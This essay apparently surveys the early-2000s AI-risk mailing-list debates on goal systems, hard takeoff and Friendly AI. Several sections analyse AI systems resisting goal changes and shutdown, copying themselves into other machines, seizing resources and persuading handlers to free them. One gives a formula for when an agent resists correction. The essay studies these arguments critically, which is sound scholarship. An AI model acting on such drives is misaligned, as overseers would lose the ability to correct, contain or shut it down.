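# Abstract argument and cognitive-systems design in the early AI risk debates

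## Who argued, where, and at what levels of abstraction

Between about 2000 and 2006, a small group of people argued, mostly on public mailing lists, about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be dangerous and how anyone could find out before it existed. By AGI they meant a system able to reason and learn across most domains as humans can. Nearly all of them thought AGI was possible, but they disagreed about method. Some reasoned about advanced AI in general, others about an agent that exists only as mathematics, and others about a particular system they hoped to build. Much of the dispute arose because people working at one of these levels found the work at another too vague or irrelevant.

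### The forums

The oldest of the lists belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s circle that a later retrospective, *a double feature on the extropians*, calls "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". (Transhumanists want people to use technology to pass the present limits of the human body and mind.) In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, More (2001), then president of the Extropy Institute, confirmed that "Perry" (Perry Metzger) had started the list, and pointed to 1991 in the institute's history. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the mailing list's notable members.

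Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported a recurring complaint that the Extropians spent too little time on practical matters. He was then launching a list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which technology changes too fast for a human mind to follow. Another list, SL4, was named for "Shock Level Four", the level of the most startling ideas about the future. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* gives the date as "around 2001", which is too late, since Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, mentioned in October 2000 that he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had exchanged comments on SL4. SL4 was moderated and had a narrower remit than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called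 it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. One member's *my recollection of how this all got started* puts AGI first among its subjects, along with the question of whether AGI would be safe by default.

In late July 2000 (on the 27th, according to Timelines), Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. According to its tax filings, its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In its 2001 announcement, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, SIAI said it was also starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. It thus meant to build such a system itself and, in the meantime, to persuade rival builders to take precautions.

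AI builders had their own mailing lists. Rubingh (1999), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people already building parts of a self-aware AI to exchange technical information. Goertzel's AGI list was the one that lasted. It must have started before 2004, its recorded founding year, because Goertzel, signing as Ben G, forwarded to it a workshop notice dated 8 November 2002 with a paper deadline of 1 March 2003. The lists overlapped heavily, and people often sent the same message to two or three of them, so engineers regularly saw general arguments written for SL4.

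### The vocabulary

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was new to these circles. In December 2001, Voss (2001) used it in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* to advertise his start-up's model to possible employees and investors. Goertzel adopted it as a milder alternative to "real AI" after Shane Legg, a young researcher, suggested it. As late as November 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, still gave *Real AI* as the main title of the collection later published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin.

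A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own program and so become more intelligent. If each improvement helps it make further ones, the result might be a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability. In an essay on the morality of AGI, Goertzel (2002) thought a hard takeoff plausible but conceded that nobody could estimate the rate of growth, and that believers' guesses ranged from minutes to years. In 2000, by Yudkowsky's account, Goertzel had been picturing a system that grew slowly inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to change his mind or to persuade him to "overdesign" for a hard takeoff.

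The disagreement about speed mattered because speed affects which methods builders can use. If ability rises over years, they can watch a mediocre system misbehave, repair it and try again. But if it rises over an afternoon, they must learn what they need to know about its goals beforehand, relying on argument or proof where other engineers would rely on experiment.

A goal system is the part of an AI that represents what it pursues and ranks actions accordingly. A supergoal is a goal valued for itself, and a subgoal is valued only because it serves another goal. In October 2000 Yudkowsky repeated, rather dismissively, an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the example, a machine asked to settle the Goldbach Conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone interfering. Settling the conjecture is the supergoal and preventing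 interference is a subgoal. Yudkowsky called an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans a "Friendly AI", and he called the property "Friendliness".

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Its program doesn't have to state a goal, and whoever controls the reward controls what the system learns to pursue. People who pictured an AI with an explicit list of supergoals therefore meant something rather different by "its goals" than people who pictured one trained by reward, and they did not always notice the difference.

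### The people, and who was building

Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and mostly self-educated, was SIAI's research fellow and the most prolific writer in the dispute. He wrote *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long proposal for a goal system, and in 2002 changed his mind about how much theory a project needs before it starts building. SIAI's software effort in these years was Flare, a programming language intended to help with the eventual AI. SIAI formally began work on it in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

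Goertzel had a team and running code. After his company Webmind Inc. closed, the Real AI Institute appealed in 2001 for $500,000 to support his group, and forecast the launch of a "baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. A month before that date, Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, was recruiting for a successor system, Novamente, which he expected to be a seed AI capable of a hard takeoff "when complete". Peter Voss was also building a system at his company, Adaptive AI. By December 2002 the project was far enough along that Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, sought staff to design training and testing tasks.

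Legg seems to have worked for Voss. The autobiographical notes attached to *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) mention him as a colleague there between 2001 and 2003. He then turned to theory under Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical agent AIXI became a test case for both sides. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, was trying to design an AGI around the mid-2000s. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who joined the argument around then, held that minds are complex systems whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from their parts.

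Two of the main figures, Bostrom and Bill Hibbard, were not building cognitive systems. Bostrom wrote about advanced AI in general. Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, favoured reinforcement learning as the basis for safe AI and thought SIAI had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that corporations and governments, rather than researchers, would set the values of the most powerful systems, and concluded that only regulation under public pressure could make those values serve everyone. If he was right, even a sound technical argument might not make anyone safer.

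### One claim at three levels

A general argument here means a claim about advanced AI that assumes no particular architecture. An early example is Yudkowsky (2000), *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*. A correspondent had asked what motive a superintelligence could have for going to the considerable trouble of exterminating humanity. Yudkowsky answered that it would have no such motive. The worry was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would use them "for spare parts". In response to the suggestion that intelligent beings value diversity, he asked how that value would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". The argument applies broadly because it doesn't depend on how the code works, but this also makes it hard to test.

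An idealised model is a mathematically defined agent that people can reason about exactly but cannot build as specified. The standard case is AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Doing this exactly would take unlimited computing power.

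A design describes a system's parts and how they interact, and its author intends the system to be built. *Creating Friendly AI* and the Novamente plans belong at this level. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002) does too. It is a questionnaire Goertzel circulated so that designers could compare their approaches point by point.

The claim that the AI will resist changes to its goals mattered to everyone in the dispute, for opposite reasons. Such resistance would prevent anyone from correcting bad goals, but it would also preserve good goals while the system rewrites itself.

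The general argument that advanced AIs will resist changes to their goals starts with a system that ranks actions by how well they serve its present goals. It will rank letting people change those goals in the same way. A version of itself with other goals would usually do less to achieve the present ones, so the system will rank that action low. The argument mostly needs evidence for its premises, which are that advanced AIs will have goals that work this way, will foresee the change, and will judge it by their current goals. One plausible example of a highly capable system that lacks any of these properties would weaken the conclusion from "will" to something like "will tend to".

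In an idealised model the claim becomes an inequality. Let *K* be the value, measured by the agent's present goal, of a future in which it keeps that goal, and *C* the value, on the same measure, of a future in which the goal has changed. Suppose resistance succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* whether or not it succeeds. Submitting is worth *C*; resisting is worth *pK* + (1 − *p*)*C* − *c*. The agent therefore resists exactly when

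*p*(*K* − *C*) > *c*.

With *K* = 100, *C* = 40 and *c* = 10, it resists only if its chance of success is better than one in six. This can be proved without an experiment, but the proof covers only what the definitions include. Hutter's AIXI, for example, is modelled as separate from the environment it acts on, so nothing in that environment can rewrite it. Proving the claim about AIXI would first require adding the possibility of rewriting to the model.

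To argue about whether a particular design would keep its goals, one has to specify where the system stores them, which processes can write to that store, and what happens when one of them tries. The evidence would be a specification detailed enough to trace the answer, and tests comparing the running program's goals before and after an attempted change. In 2002 nobody had this for an AGI. Goertzel's essay discusses Yudkowsky's scheme, in which Friendliness is the supergoal and the system keeps it intact by judging every self-modification against it. Goertzel thought the chance of this going wrong was extremely high and believed that Yudkowsky thought it fairly low. He admitted that no framework existed for calculating it, and both men were relying on intuition.

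Their disagreement also reveals an ambiguity in the general wording. The inequality is about someone else trying to alter the agent, whereas Goertzel worried that the system might alter itself, by deleting a rule or reinterpreting the rule's words as it learned. A machine could resist every outside attempt to change its goals and still end up with different ones.

A result at one level of abstraction does not necessarily hold at another. The inequality applies to a real system only to the extent that the system calculates as the model does, and a test on Novamente would have shown little about a system organised differently. This problem arose in June 2006, in an exchange over Yudkowsky's draft on AI risk. Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard could always appeal to a "different algorithm" that "in some unspecified way" lacked the problem. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that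 Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Both had a point, because a critic of a whole method must show that the fault belongs to the method, and no critic can examine a variant that its defender has not specified.

The difficulty of explaining designs also limited their value as evidence. In a passage preserved in Justin Corwin's *Fwd: Introduction* (2005), Wilson called AGI "extremely difficult to explain" and said that collaborative design did not work for anything nontrivial. Corwin disagreed, replying that a lone designer is too prone to conceptual mistakes. If Wilson was right about the difficulty of explaining a design, outsiders would find it just as hard to check a designer's assurance that the system was safe.

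### Timeline, 2000–2006

The dates for SIAI and its publications follow Timelines; the others come from the messages themselves.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4 |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found SIAI |
| 15 June 2001 | SIAI publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 28 February 2002 | Goertzel recruits for Novamente on SL4 |
| May 2002 | Goertzel's essay disputes Yudkowsky's goal system |
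| By early 2003 | The AGI list is running |
| 9 May 2003 | Hibbard sends his critique of SIAI to the AGI and SL4 lists |
| May 2004 | Yudkowsky writes "Collective Volition", a new account of what a Friendly AI should want |
| February 2005 | SIAI moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| September 2005 | Corwin brings the argument with Wilson over lone designers to SL4 |
| 13 May 2006 | First Singularity Summit, at Stanford University |
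| June 2006 | Hibbard and Yudkowsky argue across several lists over the draft on AI risk |

### What survives

The evidence consists of list archives, documents that participants published on their own websites, and later recollections. The archives are the best evidence because they are dated and preserve mistakes people made in public, but they are incomplete. A commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* noticed that about a year and a half was missing between the two main Extropians archives. Wilson's remarks come from a side list called "seedaiwannabees" and reached SL4 only because Corwin copied them there. On SL4, a party to the dispute helped decide which topics counted as advanced enough. Some collections are also openly selective. Hutter's *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* gathers messages about his own model, and Hibbard's web page links to replies he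 chose.

The surviving record is least complete for the people who were building systems. Goertzel said in 2002 that the mathematical design of Novamente filled a 300-page manuscript, which he had not published, and companies seeking investors had reasons to keep their methods private. General arguments were short enough to fit in an email, so the archives preserve them in full. A reader of the archives can easily conclude that the designers had less to say than they did, though it is equally possible that the unpublished pages would not have helped their case.

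Self-published documents kept changing after their release. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* went from version 2.0a to 2.2.0 between May and September 2000, and that September he marked large parts of his eight-month-old *Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. A description of his views in 2000 is therefore of little use unless it gives the month.

Recollections tend to make history neater than it was. Goertzel gave Muehlhauser (2013) his account of how the AGI field began, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, when the field already had a name and a history to live up to. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, SIAI was founded to accelerate AI and turned to its risks in 2005. The emphasis did shift, but the institute's statement of purpose included the word "Friendly" from the start, and Yudkowsky wrote his message about spare parts six weeks after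 its founding.

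## What general arguments about any advanced AI can establish

Yudkowsky's September 2000 message about spare parts, in the Extropians thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?", is one of the shortest general cases for danger in the dispute. It explains why a dangerous AI would need no grudge against people, but indifference alone gives an AI no reason to make the effort of harming them. Someone who sees no difference between an anthill and the soil around it will usually leave both alone. For indifference to kill people, the AI must have a use for the matter, energy or space they occupy, and the gain must outweigh the effort of taking it. Yudkowsky assumed both conditions without arguing for them.

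Yudkowsky argued that a value has to get into a program somehow. A program would have a supergoal of friendliness to humans, he wrote, "because the programming team put it there." This is a good objection to the hope that benevolence comes automatically with intelligence. It doesn't establish how hard the programmers' job is or how many teams would attempt it.

### Bostrom's paperclip maker

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) set out the general case for philosophers. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he deliberately left open how anyone would build it. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The first such system would plausibly be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to block its top goal. Even one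 on an isolated computer with only a text link to the world might persuade its handlers to release it.

Bostrom then argued that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and have no wish to free itself, or might have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible and resist anyone who tried to change that aim. The paperclip example shows that great ability and a pointless goal can go together without contradiction, but not that they usually will, and Bostrom did not claim so. He described three ways builders could get a bad result. They might make the system serve only themselves, they might mean well but make a big mistake in the goal system and end up with the paperclip maker, or they might get a world that looks attractive now but lacks something people need to flourish. He did not estimate how often builders would go wrong.

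Bostrom's argument that goals persist is firmer. An agent that judges every change by its present top goal will not deliberately replace that goal. He called the point elementary, but said that it need not apply to humans, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal. It does apply to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", and he therefore advised building one that way. His general argument thus depends on an assumption about the AI's architecture, which he stated openly, and it does not cover an AI whose motives compete as ours do.

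Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if advanced nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its use in war and then superintelligence too, whereas a superintelligence that went well could help with nanotechnology. He would hardly have given this advice if he had thought AI catastrophe nearly certain even with great care.

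### From "could" to "would"

Yudkowsky (2006) returned to the subject in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a later version of the draft he and Hibbard had argued about that June. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* credits the chapter with a warning against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, without considering whether it would have a motive. An example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The warning applies to careless arguments on every side.

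An older version of LessWrong's entry *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives two serious examples. The first is the argument that a powerful AI could overwhelm all human resistance, so nobody should build one. The second is the argument that a powerful AI could invent medical technologies that save millions of lives, so somebody should build one. Each arguer assumes, without saying so, that the AI would decide to do what it is able to do.

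The older entry also includes a much stronger claim, that nobody can make any general statement about artificial intelligences because the range of possible designs is too large. If that is literally true, it rules out both "advanced AIs will resist being shut down" and "advanced AIs will be kind". A general argument can avoid this problem by being conditional, in the form "any system with a certain property will tend to behave in a certain way". How widely it applies then depends on how many real systems have the property.

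### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind. In a talk on his company's website (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), he set aside the system he was developing and spoke about any system that acts rationally. His paper for the first conference on AGI, "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008), then gave the argument its standard example, a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argued that unless its builders take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Goertzel co-edited the conference proceedings, according to EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*.

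*AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript published as Omohundro (2009), defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Omohundro's argument did not depend on what the goal was, or on whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own program, because a better algorithm would help it in every later task. An accidental change to its goals would do equally lasting damage, so it also has reason to study itself closely and write its goals down explicitly before it changes anything.

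Omohundro next applied the expected utility theorem from economics, which says that an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in a circle. Markets and natural selection penalise only the inconsistencies that rivals are exploiting, but a self-improving AI could look for all of its own inconsistencies and remove them, so long as the repair didn't use too many resources.

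The drives follow from this picture. The robot will protect its utility function (its ranking of outcomes) for the reason Bostrom gave. It will protect itself because it can't play chess while it is off. And it will seek more space, time, energy and matter because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. This supplies the step missing from Yudkowsky's message in 2000, which is that an AI indifferent to people still has a use for the matter they are made of.

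Omohundro claimed this for "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and listed exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents, so that the system scores best by overwriting them. The function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the system might give itself a taste for revenge and reveal it to deter an opponent. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds the case of a system so poor that it accepts a marketer's money to promote his products, because otherwise it might be shut down. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He doubted that simple prohibitions would be enough, since a system with an aversion to editing its own code might build another system to do the editing.

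*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves the program searches, which doesn't include the power switch. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which would use faster hardware to search the same game more deeply. The objection doesn't apply to a robot with a model of its room that includes the plug.

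In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can play none while it is off. Whether this follows depends on how the robot's builders define the goal. "Play good chess" might mean playing well whenever there is a game, or playing as many good games as possible, and switching the robot off interferes only with the second goal. The expected utility theorem doesn't settle which goal a robot will have, because it constrains how preferences fit together but not their content. A robot that cares only about the quality of the moves it actually makes can have perfectly consistent preferences and no interest in staying on. Whether builders will produce robots that care about the future in the way Omohundro's does depends on design and training.

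Goertzel rejected the argument on other grounds. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he called it evolutionary and said it held only if many distinct AIs competed for resources. That misses most of the argument, since a lone robot has the same reason to resist a person about to unplug it. Earlier in the exchange, Goertzel made the better objection that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems may rely partly on processes that serve no stated goal, and their goals may drift. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but if he was right, Omohundro's definition fits real systems only roughly.

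### The random mind

If Omohundro's drives make a capable AI hard to correct, it matters a great deal whether its goals are good from the start. The usual general argument that its goals won't be good starts from the variety of possible minds. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner and all biological life in a slightly larger one. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

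He drew the fairly limited conclusion from the map that nobody can predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they choose a design they understand, and he thought AI builders would have to do the same. He warned that researchers might accumulate working algorithms without understanding how they combined, and still feel sure that the result would be friendly.

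The version that Goertzel kept meeting in conversation was stronger. By his account, Anna Salamon of SIAI told a class at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that the odds of a randomly picked mind being friendly are effectively zero. Written out in full, the argument needs a premise that people seldom stated:

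1. Possible minds vary enormously in what they pursue.
2. Only a tiny fraction of them value human beings.
3. Builders who take no special care over goals get, in effect, a mind picked at random.
4. So an AI built without special care will almost certainly not value human beings.

The variety of possible minds is hard to dispute. The claim about a "tiny fraction" of them is less secure, because a fraction requires a way of counting. There are infinitely many programs, and nobody has shown that any one way of weighting them is right. A software developer, commenting on a 2012 draft about this argument, pointed out that random code nearly always crashes, and that most of what survives runs in trivial loops. The relevant programs are therefore the much smaller set that are intelligent, stable and able to improve themselves, and nobody has surveyed that set. He also offered a rival guess, that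 the simplest goal compatible with self-improvement might lead an AI to protect life in general. He called this "Greenpeace by default" and considered it as baseless as the frightening version.

A weaker form of the premise seems right. Valuing people as they would want takes a lot of specific content, which most goals one could write down don't contain. Goertzel himself found the premise "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether a broad enough intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings.

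His main objection was that nobody is proposing to build a mind picked at random. He and others proposed building an AGI with a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raising it with care and bringing it into society. The odds for a random mind don't bear on that proposal without some reason to connect the two.

Suppose there are only two possible designs. Design A is harmless and design B is lethal, so half of all possible minds are lethal. If the builders have a 90% chance of ending up with A and a 10% chance of ending up with B, the risk is 10%. Swap those chances and the risk is 90%, although the proportion of lethal minds hasn't changed. Now add 998 lethal designs that nobody would ever build. The lethal share jumps from 50% to 99.9%, and the risk stays exactly where it was. In general,

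P(harm) = Σ P(*d*) × P(harm | *d*),

where the sum runs over all designs, P(*d*) is the chance that the builders end up with design *d*, and P(harm | *d*) is the chance of harm if they do. The proportion of lethal minds gives the right answer only when every design is equally likely to be built, or when the builders' choices happen to have no connection with safety.

The best answer to Goertzel is that careful builders reduce the risk only if they can tell safe designs from unsafe ones that look safe. Suppose a team is equally likely to arrive at any of 100 designs, 20 of which are safe. Its tests pass all 20 safe designs and a quarter of the 80 unsafe ones, so half of the 40 designs that pass are unsafe. If the tests passed only one unsafe design, the chance that a passing design is unsafe would fall below 5%. The team isn't picking at random, but the outcome still depends almost entirely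 on how good its tests are.

In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, the draft on which the developer had commented, Kaj Sotala (2012) argued that the tests would be bad. Sotala, who was working for the institute, granted that Goertzel's complaint was valid and started from Goertzel's own proposal. He argued that people sooner or later lose control of the AGI, and from then on its behaviour depends on the concepts that make up its goals. Common-sense concepts have no fully satisfactory definitions, and human behaviour is consistent with many different models of what people mean, so a learner without human biases would probably settle on a wrong model. People also could not read the machine's concepts off its program. They would have to infer them from outside, so they could not safely find out whether an AGI that seemed Friendly really was.

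A critic asked why a superintelligent machine with the goal "Make people happy" would not work out what its makers had meant. Sotala replied that an AI does not stand apart from its programming and interpret it, just as a hungry person doesn't consider why hunger evolved and stop being hungry if the reason is unconvincing. Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really meant by a request. By Sotala's argument, this works only if the system already has the goal of acting on what it finds.

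Sotala's argument is much better than the random-pick argument because it explains how careful people could fail. But it is less general, because it depends on how a particular system learns concepts, how closely its biases resemble ours and how well people can inspect it. Goertzel could have answered that a roughly human-like architecture would supply some of the missing biases, and they would then have been debating a specific design.

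### Possible, likely, nearly certain

Goertzel had asked for a full argument two years earlier, after readers of his blog told him that working on AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. His project was OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente that SIAI had helped fund in 2008, and he had also held the title of Director of Research at SIAI for a time. In Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument anywhere, so he constructed one himself.

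He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The full text, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried on its website, lists four claims behind the idea and gives his opinion of each.

| Claim | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| A random mind would very probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced |
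| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon diverge from them | Doubtful: human values already vary and change, and seem fairly robust |
| Hard takeoffs are fairly likely above some level of intelligence, and people could do little to stop them | Possible, with unknown odds, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human |
| A hard takeoff from a design not provably Friendly would very probably produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist | He had no strong sense of the probability and expected experiments with early AGIs to help |

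Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts these claims, but his reason for rejecting the fragility of value is weak. He was thinking of variation among people, who share nearly all of their mental machinery. That variation is little evidence of what happens when a different kind of mind learns roughly human values. His position on hard takeoff was stronger, because neither side had a way of estimating the odds.

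Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, showed that someone could reject the takeoff claim and still expect AIs with values unlike ours. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. But he thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we dislike. He considered this acceptable, if not ideal, and saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon.

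Much of the dispute came from people conflating three conclusions: that advanced AI could destroy humanity, that it probably will unless someone takes special care, and that it almost certainly will.

One coherent example is enough to show that harm is possible, and Bostrom's paperclip maker is a good candidate. But in 2012 Goertzel suspected, based only on intuition, that no real superintelligence could be strictly obsessed with something as stupid as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. A commenter on Hanson's post gave a decent reply. He wrote that it is easy to sketch a machine that specifies its goal in one part and solves problems in another, as a pocket calculator already does, and he saw no barrier to enlarging the problem-solving part indefinitely.

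Knowing that AGI could cause harm is not enough to decide what to do about it. According to Goertzel, when he pressed SIAI's supporters on the Scary Idea, they retreated to saying that the risk wasn't zero and that the stakes were so high that it was better to be safe than sorry. But not building AGI also carries risks. Bostrom worried about facing nanotechnology without a superintelligence to help, and Goertzel about the people who die every day of diseases that AGI might cure. Choosing between these dangers requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

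To show that harm is likely by default, one has to argue about what builders will do and which mistakes they will fail to notice. Omohundro's drives and Sotala's argument about tests are both relevant. The drives suggest that a mistake would be hard to correct once the system was powerful. Neither argument shows how probable harm is, and both depend on features that some designs may lack.

Near certainty is much harder to establish, because every step has to be close to certain. Suppose the case requires a hard takeoff, then bad goals, then a failure to stop the system, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is about 73%, which would be ample reason to stop building but is not "almost sure". To reach 99% by this route, each step would have to be about 99.7% likely. Other routes to disaster would raise the total, but someone claiming near certainty would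 have to argue for those as well.

In a March 2012 debate with Goertzel, Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, said that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute" but that no clear, formal argument for it had appeared, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning. In a recent paper, he and Salamon had claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, which Goertzel found almost too obvious to dispute. In *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel allowed that the arguments for existential risk had some logical foundation.

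## Creating Friendly AI and the turn to goal-system design

Whether an AI will be good depends on which AI people build. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) therefore asked a narrower engineering question: which goal system would make an AI behave well, and keep it behaving well while it rewrote its own program? The document is almost as long as a book and opens with praise from Goertzel, who was disputing its central claim within a year.

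Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, because a self-improving AI would outgrow it. He also wanted builders to be cautious in the way bridge engineers are, planning for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, where a cautious investor in a toll bridge would assume half. For an AI, this meant planning for a takeoff within weeks or hours, a machine able to hide its thoughts, and programmers who make "fundamental philosophical errors". The last assumption shaped the design most, because if the programmers are going to get the goals wrong, the AI has to be able to repair the goals they give it.

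### Why he began with human instincts

Before describing the design, Yudkowsky spent thirty pages on the differences between AIs and people. His main example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched makes fists before thinking about whether hitting back will help. A young AI might only decide to stand somewhere else next time. One that knew more about people would realise that the fist would follow it, and might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. To invent retaliation, it would have to see the attacker as an opponent, work out that people hit less when they expect to be hit back, and conclude that discouraging attacks served one of its own goals. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them a complex instinct to retaliate, and Yudkowsky argued that such an instinct doesn't appear in source code by accident.

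People often replied that an AI would find retaliation useful and turn it into a reflex. Yudkowsky thought this made sense only for brains. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so an animal needs its reactions ready in advance. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can work out the reason for retaliating each time and lose almost no time. A reflex would also fire when retaliation damaged the goals it was supposed to serve, so the AI would have good reason not to install one.

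Yudkowsky said the same of selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on "I". He argued that an AI would have no self-interest to hold back unless somebody added it. Someone who pictures an unselfish AI as a person holding back self-interest will expect that self-interest to break out one day.

Yudkowsky thought the analogy with humans kept people from asking how to design an AI's goals, because it made them plan for a rebellion. They proposed ways to enslave the AI, or added endless special clauses to its orders, as if bargaining with a hostile genie. These proposals all start with an AI that already has different goals from its builders, and in his view the builders have lost by then. He thought the useful work came earlier, in designing whatever determines the AI's goals.

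The argument removes a reason to expect hostility without showing that an AI would be kind. An AI with no selfish instincts may still protect itself to achieve some other goal, as Omohundro later argued. The claim about instincts is also strongest for hand-written programs. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature. This exception matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because a machine that learns from human writing can pick up human behaviour without having evolved as humans did.

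### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work of creating Friendly AI into three problems. Friendliness content is the problem of getting an AI to judge particular cases correctly, such as that of a terminally ill patient who asks a doctor for a lethal injection. Acquisition is the problem of building an AI that can learn to judge such cases. Structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn and wants its mistakes corrected.

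Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but he expected AI researchers to solve it anyway. A machine that could not learn difficult concepts would not be intelligent enough to need Friendliness. Researchers might not solve structure, because they could build a brilliant learner without giving it a reason to learn what people value.

This argument passes too quickly over how the AI learns what people value. A machine's mistakes about physics show up when its predictions fail, but a mistaken idea of what people value can go on producing accurate predictions, and only people can object to it. Sotala later argued that a learner without human biases would probably settle on a wrong model of what people mean, and that problem applies here. A well-structured goal system helps because the AI will at least listen to the objections, but it doesn't ensure that the AI understands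 them.

Yudkowsky provisionally adopted what he called "volition-based Friendliness" as the content of the AI's goals. The AI should avoid causing anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, try to prevent such things, and otherwise try to do what people ask. He regarded this content as a small part of the design. He thought that if the structure was good enough, someone with no ethical theory who answered the AI's questions on gut instinct might end up with the same AI as an expert would, though he stressed the "might".

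### One supergoal

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI has a single supergoal, Friendliness. Everything else it pursues is a subgoal, which has value only to the extent that the AI expects it to contribute to Friendliness. If the AI predicts that B will lead to A, and A is valuable, then B is valuable for as long as both remain true.

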